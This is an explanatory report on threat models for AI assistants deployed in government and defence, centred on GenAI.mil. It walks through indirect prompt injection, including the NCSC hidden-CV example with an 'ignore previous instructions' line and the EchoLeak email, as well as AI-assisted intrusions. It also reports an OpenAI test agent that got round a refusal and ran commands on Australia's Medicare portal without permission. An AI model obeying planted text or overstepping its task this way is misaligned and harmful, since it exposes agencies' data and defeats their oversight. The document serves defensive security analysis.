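# Threat models for commercial AI assistants in government and defence

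## What is deployed, and what a threat model must describe

Companies such as Google, OpenAI and xAI build commercial AI assistants on their large language models and sell them to public bodies or adapt them for government staff. A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This lets it answer questions, summarise reports, draft letters and write software. Civil servants and soldiers use these products mostly for office work. Newer versions can also search an agency's files, read mail and operate other software on the user's behalf.

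A threat model describes what an organisation wants to protect, from whom, through which entry points, and under which assumptions. Security staff use it to decide which safeguards a system needs. Agencies have long written threat models for mail servers, file stores and databases. An assistant sits on top of all three, but some of what holds for them does not hold for it. Knowing what governments have installed and how a request travels through it helps identify these differences.

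### GenAI.mil

The main example is GenAI.mil, a web platform run by the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors use it to reach commercial assistants from their office computers. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), the launch announcement from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), mentions two features that matter for security. One is retrieval, which fetches documents or web pages and places them in the model's input before it answers. The other is a link to Google Search, which lets answers draw on the open web.

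The rollout was abrupt. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, recalled that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". The CDAO promised free training, but a week later the soldiers and officials interviewed for DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) had seen no comprehensive guide. A senior Army official described colleagues who saw the launch message and wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. This small anecdote bears on the threat model because many of the platform's users had never worked with a language model before and had little basis for telling normal behaviour from abnormal.

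In March 2026 the platform expanded from answering questions to taking actions, when Google added Agent Designer, which lets staff build agents by describing what they want in plain language. An agent is an assistant that can take actions through tools without a person approving each step, and a tool is any software function the assistant can call, such as sending mail, running a search or changing a record. Google's own announcement, *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), emphasises that building an agent takes no programming skill. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* says the agents can carry out multi-step tasks, use various data sources and be used by a whole team immediately.

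Staff adopted the tool quickly. A Pentagon official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) counted more than 103,000 agents and 1.1 million sessions by mid-April, less than five weeks after the tool became available. A session is one use of one agent by one person, so each agent had run about eleven times on average. A popular agent may run thousands of times a week and another only once, but the figures suggest that there are many agents that one person or office built and few others have ever looked at. The popular ones draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which a human is supposed to check before submitting them.

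Two more suppliers joined on 31 August 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and "custom GPTs", versions of the assistant that a user sets up for one purpose. The Department of War intends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok for Government, from Starshield AI, adds persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" that the Department of War says "capture and scale institutional knowledge". OpenAI had announced its part in February, and Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported months of security testing before ChatGPT Mil went live. Officials had once expected to add Anthropic's Claude as well, but it is absent because of a dispute over the terms of military use.

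By the end of August the department had registered more than 1.7 million unique users, out of a workforce of over 3 million. Growth had slowed by then. The count passed one million within two months of launch, stood above 1.6 million in late June, and was already close to 1.7 million at the start of July. It includes everyone who has ever joined the platform. The number of weekly users may be much smaller, and a careful risk assessment would include it too, but the total is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs only one careless user.

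On 13 November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Existing programmes continue under the new name, and the department plans to add more models to GenAI.mil, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. On 24 November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts had urged the office to publish more about its work, as its predecessor did.

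Wider data sharing is a less visible change but may matter more. Andrew Mapes, the office's second-in-command, told a conference on 20 October that the leadership expects every part of the department to open its data to others: "you are going to share your data, you're going to expose your data". MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that he described GenAI.mil as a way to bring models to repositories that staff could not effectively use before. The CDAO (2026) had already started in June to move the data behind GAMECHANGER, its search service for defence policy, into the platform.

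### What the approval covers

All three assistants on GenAI.mil are approved for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) at Impact Level 5. CUI is unclassified US government information that rules require its holders to protect. The Pentagon's Impact Levels grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. Level 5 covers CUI and other sensitive unclassified data, and Level 6 covers data up to Secret. Breaking Defense (2026) calls Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

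Such an approval rests on an authorisation to operate, an official's formal decision that a system's residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards are in place, is acceptable. The decision concerns the place where the data sits and the controls around it, not whether a given model suits a given job. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) drew this distinction when the new assistants arrived. A cloud environment may keep outsiders off its servers while the assistant inside it reads a hostile document that a member of staff uploaded in good faith. Level 5 approval is evidence about the environment, but only weak evidence about how the assistant would behave when it reads such a document.

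DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight technology companies signed agreements on 1 May 2026 to deploy their AI on the department's classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, had already said in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026) that agents would go first to unclassified networks, because most users are there, and then to classified and top secret ones. A weakness that the department tolerates at Level 5 could therefore carry over to classified networks with the product.

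### Civilian agencies and narrower tools

Deployment is more scattered outside the Pentagon because each agency buys for itself. Anthropic counts around 500 federal, state and local government organisations in the United States that use Claude. A purchasing agreement of 27 October 2026 extends discounted access to all three branches of the federal government and to state, local, tribal and territorial bodies, and includes authorised environments for sensitive unclassified work. In Utah, 34 software developers from ten state agencies tried the product for four weeks. These numbers come from the supplier, and Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* (2026) noted that nobody had verified them independently. They still show how much the customers vary. A state agency with a few dozen users and no security operation of its own may be running much the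 same model as a federal department.

Some government assistants serve a narrow purpose. The US Army's recruiters have a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which answers questions about waivers and procedures from a curated collection of approved guidance. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes both this chatbot and a much more ambitious agent, built by a Pentagon task force with cyber officers of the 101st Airborne Division, that cut one of the officers' workflows from 100 hours to 15. An outsider who wanted to mislead the recruiters' chatbot would have to get false text into the approved collection. An assistant that searches the web is easier to mislead, since anyone can publish a web page. A threat model therefore has to distinguish between these two kinds of assistant.

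### The parts of an assistant

The core of a deployed assistant is the model, a large file of numbers that the supplier fixed during training, together with the program that runs it. It takes in text (and often images) and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, not the model itself, stores past conversations, connects to networks and keeps the list of who may see which file.

The first addition is a set of system instructions, which the surrounding software places ahead of each conversation. The supplier writes some of them, the agency may write more, and the creator of an agent adds a description of the agent's job. The model processes these instructions as additional text and usually, but not always, follows them, unlike a configuration setting in ordinary software, which switches a function on or off.

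Retrieval sources range from a few files the user picked to a departmental collection such as GAMECHANGER's, or the web. Users can't always tell who controls these sources. In December 2025 a defence official told DefenseScoop that Gemini on GenAI.mil appeared to draw on cached web content by default, and that the average user would not know to look for the setting that turns this off. Google's representative replied only in general terms and pointed to a document on how the company curates its index. The claim rests on one anonymous official's impression of a week-old product, and the default may have changed since. Earlier defence assistants relied on collections that units put together themselves.

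An assistant acts on other systems through tools. The model itself only produces text in an agreed format that names a function and its details, for instance "send mail, to this address, with this body". Software outside the model then carries out the request. That software can use the user's own permissions or those of a more powerful service account, and this choice is one of the most consequential in the design.

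Memory is whatever the software keeps from one conversation and feeds into a later one, as with Grok's persistent projects and playbooks. It saves people from having to explain their work again, but a false or hostile sentence, once stored, can reappear weeks later with no trace of where it came from.

Logs record prompts, retrieved passages, answers and tool calls, and investigators need them to reconstruct an incident. They also contain a second copy of everything sensitive that staff have typed, which is why several service members asked DefenseScoop's reporters who could see their queries and how long they were kept.

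All of this runs in a cloud operated by the supplier or one of its partners. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) states that the product runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure, that data stays isolated there, and that OpenAI does not train its public or commercial models on that data. If the isolation works as described, it prevents government text from leaking into a public product, but it does not control what the assistant does with the text inside the cloud.

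### One request, step by step

Suppose a logistics officer has three contractors' proposals in a project folder. She types, "Compare the delivery dates in these proposals with current policy and mail the result to my section head." Products differ in detail, but the sequence is typical.

1. The platform checks who she is, writes her request to the log and begins to assemble the model's input. System instructions go in first, then anything relevant from the project's memory, then her sentence.
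2. The model produces a request to search. The retrieval software looks through the folder and the policy collection, perhaps also the web, and copies the best-matching passages into the same input.
3. The model works through the enlarged input and writes a comparison, followed by a tool call that names the mail function, the section head's address and the text to send.
4. The platform executes the call, either at once or after the officer clicks "approve", and adds the outcome to the input so that the model can continue.
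5. The officer sees a short confirmation. The log now holds the whole exchange, and the project's memory may hold part of it.

The officer wrote one sentence, but most of what the model received came from the supplier, the agency, the people who wrote the policy and three companies that want a contract. Each handover is a trust boundary, a point where data or requests pass between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The companies' text crosses one when it enters the input, and the model's output crosses another when the platform turns it into a mail. In a conventional mail program the officer would handle both steps herself, but here she sees only the beginning and end of the process.

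### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model has four parts: assets, adversaries, entry points and assumptions. An ordinary cloud office service with mail, shared files and a word processor illustrates each.

The assets are the messages and documents, the accounts that open them, the accuracy of the records, and the service itself, because an office cannot work without its mail. The adversaries are foreign intelligence services, criminals after money, insiders who abuse or carelessly exceed their access, and, in a thorough threat model, the supplier's administrators. They get in through stolen passwords, malicious attachments and links, unpatched software, folders shared too widely, and the supplier's maintenance channels.

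Assumptions are the easiest part of a threat model to leave unwritten because they seem too obvious to state, yet each one justifies a familiar safeguard. Mail filters look for executable code and dangerous links, on the assumption that plain prose cannot trigger any action. Testers examine a release before it goes live, assuming that it will behave afterwards as it did in the test. An official authorises a system as described and expects to be told of any major change. Administrators set access rights file by file, assuming that a person who may open each file may safely know what all of them contain taken together. These assumptions are reasonable approximations for mail and file storage, and decades of practice rest on them.

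An assistant breaks four of them:

1. *Reading a document is harmless.* The assistant takes a document's text into the same input as its user's instructions, so a sentence in the document can work as a command, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.
2. *Software does only what its code says.* A model's behaviour depends on numbers that nobody can read as rules and on whatever text it has just received, so inspecting the code does not tell a reviewer what the assistant will do.
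3. *A system approved once stays the same.* The supplier can replace the model, staff can build new agents and administrators can connect new data, all while the product keeps its name and its place on the approved list.
4. *Access rights on single files protect what the files reveal together.* An assistant with proper access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which units will be unready next month, although no file contains that assessment and nobody ever decided who may see it.

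## Who the adversaries are and what they can now do

It is more useful to sort an AI assistant's adversaries by how much access they need to influence it than by who they are, because the assistant reads text from people who have no account on it. Threat models for office software usually sort adversaries by identity, such as spies, criminals and disloyal staff. But a fraudster and an intelligence service face the same limits when they try to influence an assistant by publishing a web page, and the same safeguards work against both.

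### Six positions, from least access to most

An attacker who plants text on a public web page needs only a place to publish. Any assistant that searches the web or opens links can bring that text into the model's input, next to the user's request. The attacker can't choose which official will come across the page, and can't see the answer unless the assistant can send data out, for example by fetching an address that the page supplies. Without such a channel, the attacker is mostly limited to slanting the answer.

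An attacker who emails an official can choose whom to target, as can a company that submits a bid or a citizen who fills in a form, since in each case the text ends up among the official's own papers. If the assistant can both read the mailbox and send mail, a single instruction in that text could make it find confidential information and send it out. An attacker who uses email needs an address, which many agencies publish, and leaves behind a message that investigators can find.

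Some adversaries have an account and type into the assistant directly. They may be staff, contractors or people who have taken over one of their logins. They can ask the assistant to search everything the account can open, try jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to break its usage rules) and, on a platform such as GenAI.mil, build agents that colleagues will use. A stolen login is now more useful because the thief can ask for a summary of a mailbox that would have taken days to read.

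An insider has an account, knows which sources colleagues trust, and may have the right to change them. They could edit a policy document that the assistant retrieves for thousands of others, or share an agent with altered instructions. An administrator could connect a new data source or read the logs. Access controls do little to stop these actions because the insider's job permits them.

The product's suppliers and the contributors of its training data act before the product reaches the agency. A supplier's engineer can change the model or the software around it for every customer at once. A contributor may be a firm that sells training examples, or a stranger whose web page ends up in the training data. The stranger has no more access than any other web author, but text from that page may influence the model permanently, so this ranking of adversaries by access does not show how much harm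 each can do.

A state service can combine all of these positions and can wait. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who did much of this in one campaign. The operator phished diplomats for access to their cloud mail, took over at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers, and exported whole mailboxes. According to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*, Anthropic considers the methods consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that the United States and Britain link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The campaign targeted mailboxes and devices, but an attacker who controls a mailbox in one ministry can also use its trusted address to write to an assistant in another.

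Adversaries can move from one level of access to another. An attacker who starts out only able to send email gains access to a user's account once a phishing message works. Attackers' own use of AI matters to an assistant's threat model largely because it makes such moves easier and faster.

### How far attackers' own AI has come

The most careful measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, is based on self-contained hacking tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

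In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, which is nearly threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is nearly sixfold growth in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can no longer show where such a model would begin to fail.

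AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks, including a 32-step simulation called "The Last Ones". Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, two years after the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A later version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview improved between versions under the same name, so a threat model can't rely on product names to track capability.

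These simulated networks have no defenders, and each exercise begins after the break-in. The results show what an intruder could do inside a poorly guarded network, but little about how one would get into a well-monitored network. In the single-task tests, AISI capped how much text a model could process and used simple supporting software, so those results understate what a well-funded attacker could achieve. Both limits matter for a state agency with no security operation of its own, because its network resembles AISI's undefended one more closely than the Pentagon's does.

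In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI carried out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using AI in this way. People still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material, while groups of agents did most of the work in between. The Russian-speaking operator's agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, two of whose members were undergraduates, had agents search the software of network appliances for flaws. One of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the manufacturer, in one month.

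Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can see only what happens on its own product. Google draws on different evidence, and in May 2026 its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a criminal group built the exploit to bypass two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, and that the group's own errors probably spoiled it.

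Six months later the errors mattered less. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported Google's account of a system called exploit_agent. According to an Odia-language article on Google's findings (ETV Bharat, 2026), the system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch had repaired, then wrote an exploit and ran it. In at least one case the attack came within hours of the patch. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, against a monthly average of 8 in 2025. One month is a small sample, and the count does not separate flaws found by AI from those found by people. ETV Bharat also noted that attackers still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and Otto noted that the new tools leave noisy traces.

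Attackers no longer need to build such systems themselves. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available framework that automates an intrusion from reconnaissance to data theft. In some cases intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. Researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control consoles by early November. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* relayed a New York Times report that US officials suspect China-linked hackers of using ARTEX against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. The FBI's alert did not make that connection, China denies involvement, and investigators have not established whether the intruders obtained anything particularly sensitive.

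For a government assistant, these changes affect stolen accounts soonest. An intruder who obtains an administrator's login in three hours can use the assistant's search function well before a weekly log review would reveal the intrusion. The connectors, web interfaces and file stores around the model also need faster patching, because attackers can now use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* concluded more generally that defenders get less warning and that less skilled attackers can do specialist work. Attackers can also now vary their wording easily, so a filter that recognises known hostile sentences can miss new versions, just as a malware scanner can miss a program that is rewritten after every detection.

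### Does public availability help the attacker?

Many people assume that a commercial assistant is easier to attack than a system built in secret, because an adversary can practise on it. The argument has three premises:

1. The adversary can use the model that the government uses, or a similar one.
2. Attacks that work on that model also work on the government version.
3. Practising leaves no trace at the target.

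If all three hold, the adversary can finish developing an attack before using it on the agency, which never sees the failed attempts. Attackers already do this with other products. The Changsha group, for example, tested its exploits on laboratory copies of the appliances it meant to attack. But an assistant is harder to copy because it includes the agency's own instructions, data and tools.

*Access to the model.* Google found that groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia have all used Gemini in their operations (McCann, 2026, *State-Sponsored Hackers Turn Google's AI Into Full-Spectrum Attack Assistant*). Gemini was also the first model family offered on GenAI.mil. An outsider may not know which version a government product is running on a given day, but can usually get access to a similar one.

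Restricting access to a model makes it harder for adversaries to practise on than customising it does. Anthropic reserves some of its strongest models for approved users, and it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen routes to a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. This evidence comes from the company that imposed the restrictions and covers only the misuse it detected. It still suggests that a government using a restricted model would force most adversaries to practise on a weaker related model, unless they stole the restricted one. But the assistants that millions of office staff use are adapted commercial products, and adversaries can largely still practise on the models behind them.

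The argument is weakest on transfer to the government version. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how much the setting matters. It reports 5,200 controlled experiments with 13 models and four ways of presenting a web page to them. The models seldom followed instructions planted in the page. The rate was 8 percent at most, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and it fell when the page kept its structure. The same planted instruction can therefore work on one model and fail on another, or fail because the retrieval software prepares the page differently.

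A government version adds its own system instructions, filters, document collections and tools. An attacker outside the agency can learn which kinds of wording a model tends to follow, and that knowledge should partly carry over to the government version. The names of the tools and the way the platform marks retrieved text are harder to guess. But the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected were mostly crude and not refined against a particular target, so an adversary who practises would do better than 8 percent.

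An imperfect copy may also be enough when each attempt takes little effort. According to Anthropic, the criminal group that wanted the pre-release model found one successful way into an AI company and repeated it, with slight changes for each target, against about thirty others over roughly four days. Anthropic did not report how many of those attempts worked, so the episode shows only that the method could be reused with little effort.

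Attackers' practice leaves no trace at the target agency, which cannot see what happens on someone else's account. The supplier can see it, though, and Anthropic bans accounts and passes what it learns to the authorities. To get round this, attackers can practise with stolen access keys, so that the activity appears under the legitimate owner's name, as a hacktivist did for a month. They can also run a model on their own or hijacked machines, as the espionage group UNC6508 did after breaking into US hospitals. DCNews' *Hackerii folosesc sisteme autonome de inteligență artificială pentru atacuri în masă* reported Google's view that the local model let the group avoid commercial providers' monitoring.

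An attacker will find it hard to practise on a close copy of a government assistant without being watched. The closest copy is the supplier's public product, which the supplier monitors. A model on the attacker's own machine is private but a poorer copy, so fewer attacks will transfer to the real target. The attacker will then need more attempts there, and each one leaves a trace in the logs. Stolen keys ease this problem until someone notices the theft.

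Public availability also helps defenders. Google pays outside researchers who report weaknesses in its AI products, and they can examine a public assistant far more easily than a secret one. An agency can also test attacks on its exact configuration, which no outsider can do. Commercial availability does make an adversary's first attempt more likely to succeed, which is a good reason not to treat a clean log as evidence of safety, but it does not guarantee that the attack will work.

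### Prompt injections in actual use

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on indirect prompt injection came from researchers' demonstrations. Several organisations have now looked for it in the wild, and how much they found depends heavily on where they looked.

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers first matched typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most matches came from articles about prompt injection, so they had Gemini judge whether each passage was out of place, then checked the results by hand. Most of the remaining passages were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests for AI systems to stay away. A few were unsophisticated attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave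 no absolute number with that figure, and the archive leaves out most social media.

Khodayari and colleagues worked at a similar scale and did publish counts. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, they confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one affected page in every 100,000. Most of the injections came from a small number of templates. About 70 percent were in parts of the page that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata, so an official who opened the page to check it would not see them.

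Attackers with money at stake have gone further. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a page advertising fake "military glasses" with hidden text that told an AI advertising reviewer to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, lists 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing such instructions. It also describes attempts to make agents delete databases and send $5,000 to a stranger. Unit 42 could rarely see what happened next, so it graded these cases by what the attacker wanted, and a "critical" rating may describe an attack that never worked. It knew of no confirmed success against a working advertising reviewer. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks.

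The Russian-speaking group that later pursued thirty AI companies had planted instructions that made an AI vendor's automated testing environment reveal its access keys. Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to extract keys from services that pass requests on to commercial models. These victims were technology companies whose systems held valuable credentials and automatically processed text from outsiders. A government AI agent with a powerful service account would have both features.

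Evidence of prompt injection attacks on governments is thinner than the warnings imply. Citing open-source reporting, the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) told US state and local bodies in March that attackers "are already testing" such attacks to steal information and gain access. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* went through the report's examples, most of which are proofs of concept. One real case occurred in July 2025, when an update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant, contained a prompt that told the agent to delete files and cloud data. Because that prompt arrived in the product's own software, the case was an attack through the supplier and is little evidence of the threat from hostile web pages. The Center has stronger evidence that governments are exposed. In a 2025 survey, 82 percent of the state and territorial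 technology chiefs who took part reported that staff used generative AI in daily work, up from 53 percent a year earlier.

No public account up to early December 2026 appears to tie a state to a prompt injection against a government assistant. States may not need the technique yet, because ordinary phishing still works; the Russian-speaking operator used it to take mail from at least eight organisations. Such attacks may also be happening unseen. Scans of the public web do not cover mailboxes, an assistant that follows a planted instruction may show its user nothing unusual, and an agency that found such an attack might classify the finding. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, expects that "our adversaries will spend significant time and resources" on these attacks, the Marine Corps Times reported. A threat model should record state-run injection as feasible but undocumented.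 The lack of public accounts does not show that states have not tried it, but there is no basis yet for assigning it a frequency.

### The Medicare portal: an intrusion without an adversary

The attackers described so far all had motives, but in June 2026 an AI agent broke into a government system without anyone asking it to or planting an instruction to do so. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending, in what ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* described as an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

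Early on 19 June, Australian time, the OpenAI agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from documents tabled in parliament. The agent found that it could run commands on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this to read parts of program files and settings, list other files, and create and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept a way back in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the system had blocked the agent and that it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

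Nobody in the Australian government noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs, and on 10 September wrote to a public mailbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's message. He also called the breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

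A threat model that defines an adversary by hostile intent would exclude this event. The portal's operators could not have used intent to recognise it either, because an intruder's commands look the same to a server whatever their origin. Classifying adversaries by access works better. The agent had the same access as any anonymous visitor to a public website, and it achieved what defenders would normally expect of a human intruder. Kwon told the inquiry that others might do deliberately what OpenAI's agent had done by accident.

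Intent still helps to predict what follows a break-in. A spy would have tried to stay in the system, hide the traces and look for a route to more valuable systems, whereas this agent was looking for statistics. Australian officials rated the impact as low, a judgement that would have been unsafe if a foreign intelligence service had sent the same commands.

The case also bears on governments' own agents. An official may give an agent a legitimate task, and if the agent meets a refusal, it may try to get round it, possibly inside the agency's network and with the agency's permissions. How often a deployed product would do this is unknown, and a rate from an internal model without normal safeguards would not settle it. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways. A threat model for an assistant that can act therefore needs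 an entry for the agent itself, starting from a task given in good faith. The Medicare intrusion involved no hostile instructions, so screening web pages and mail for them would not have stopped it.

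## Instructions hidden in documents, mail and web pages

Indirect prompt injection works only through hostile text, which an assistant may obey as if its user had written it. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had encountered no such text, so indirect prompt injection did not cause the break-in.

### How text in a document becomes a command

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, explains the attack with a job application. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post of December 2025, describes a recruitment tool in which a language model scores applicants' CVs. He is the Centre's technical director for platforms research. If one candidate cheats, the attack runs like this:

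1. The employer writes a standing instruction that tells the model to score whether each CV meets the requirements.
2. The candidate adds a sentence that a human reader won't see, perhaps in white letters on a white page. It tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.
3. The tool extracts the text from the file. This step usually discards the colour of the letters, so the hidden sentence now looks like any other.
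4. The tool joins the employer's instruction and the CV into a single input.
5. The model continues that input. If the continuation follows the candidate's sentence, the recruiter sees a recommendation to interview and nothing that explains it.

A job candidate who hides instructions in a CV only has to guess that a model will read it, and needs no account or malware. A public body can't avoid the problem by refusing documents from strangers, because much of its work is reading applications, bids and complaints.

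Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker, though people often confuse the two. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak as defeating the model designer's intentions and a prompt injection as defeating the user's. The categories overlap because planted text may also try to make a model break its usage rules. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore treats jailbreaking as a possible form or goal of prompt injection.

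Safeguards against jailbreaks work poorly against hidden instructions. A supplier can train a model to refuse to explain how to build a weapon, because that request is suspect whoever makes it. But officials ask for files to be sent to an address every day, and such a request is harmful only because of where it comes from. Disciplining users who misbehave does not help either, because the user is the victim of the attack.

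### The argument that the risk can only be reduced

Security staff tend to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to a database. A poorly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into such a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it. Many large organisations had this flaw, and The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of the 2010s.

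Developers eventually closed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately. The database engine then can't treat the entry as a command, whatever it contains. David C considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar repair is on its way for language models. His argument has four steps:

1. A language model does one thing. It takes the text so far and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one.
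2. Instructions and data both reach it as tokens in the same text, and nothing in the model inherently separates them.
3. Defences that detect attacks, mark the data or train the model to favour its instructions therefore lay a distinction over a technology that lacks one.
4. Prompt injection may thus never have a complete fix of the kind that parameterised queries gave databases, and designers can only make attacks less likely or less damaging.

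He concludes that a model is an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without those privileges tricks into using them for the trickster's benefit. Developers can usually fix this in ordinary software, but the problem persists in language models, so he advises organisations not to use one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which proves less than it may seem to. A program that predicts tokens can still learn to treat two kinds of text differently, just as it learns to answer a French question in French. But training can't guarantee that the learned distinction will hold for every possible wording. The argument is therefore strong against anyone who promises to stop prompt injection, but it includes no estimate of how often attacks succeed. David C himself writes only of "a good chance"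 that no proper fix will come. For an authorising official, prompt injection therefore stays on the list of open risks, with an attack success rate recorded beside it, whereas SQL injection can come off the list once a tester has checked the code.

Offices already accept a similar risk from people, since forged letters deceive clerks and no ministry has dismissed its clerks for that reason. The risk from assistants can spread further because thousands of them may run the same model and share its weaknesses, whereas a letter that deceives one clerk may fail with the next. Anthropic makes this point in the July 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 5, which says that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it.

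The strongest reply to the NCSC has two versions. One is that better architecture will supply the missing boundary between instructions and data. David C himself recommends designs in which ordinary software, not the model, decides what may happen after the model has read untrusted text. Microsoft has developed one called FIDES, which tracks the flow of information through an agent. It is meant to block injections deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Such designs accept David C's premises, because the model can still be confused, but they limit the harm its confusion can do, as the section on permissions, tools and agents describes. There is still little evidence on how well these designs withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found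 results consistent with their being harder to beat than detection inside the model, but stressed that the results don't establish this.

Supporters of the other version expect training to teach models the distinction so well that successful attacks become too rare to matter. Only measurement can show whether they are right, and the results have changed a great deal since early 2025.

### EchoLeak

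A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows what an injection can do in a finished product. Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, which many public bodies use. Researchers at Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. They named it EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case.

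The attacker needed to send only one email, with no attachment or malware. The email looked like a normal business request to its human recipient, but it included a line, presented as a compliance rule, instructing the assistant not to mention the email in its answer.

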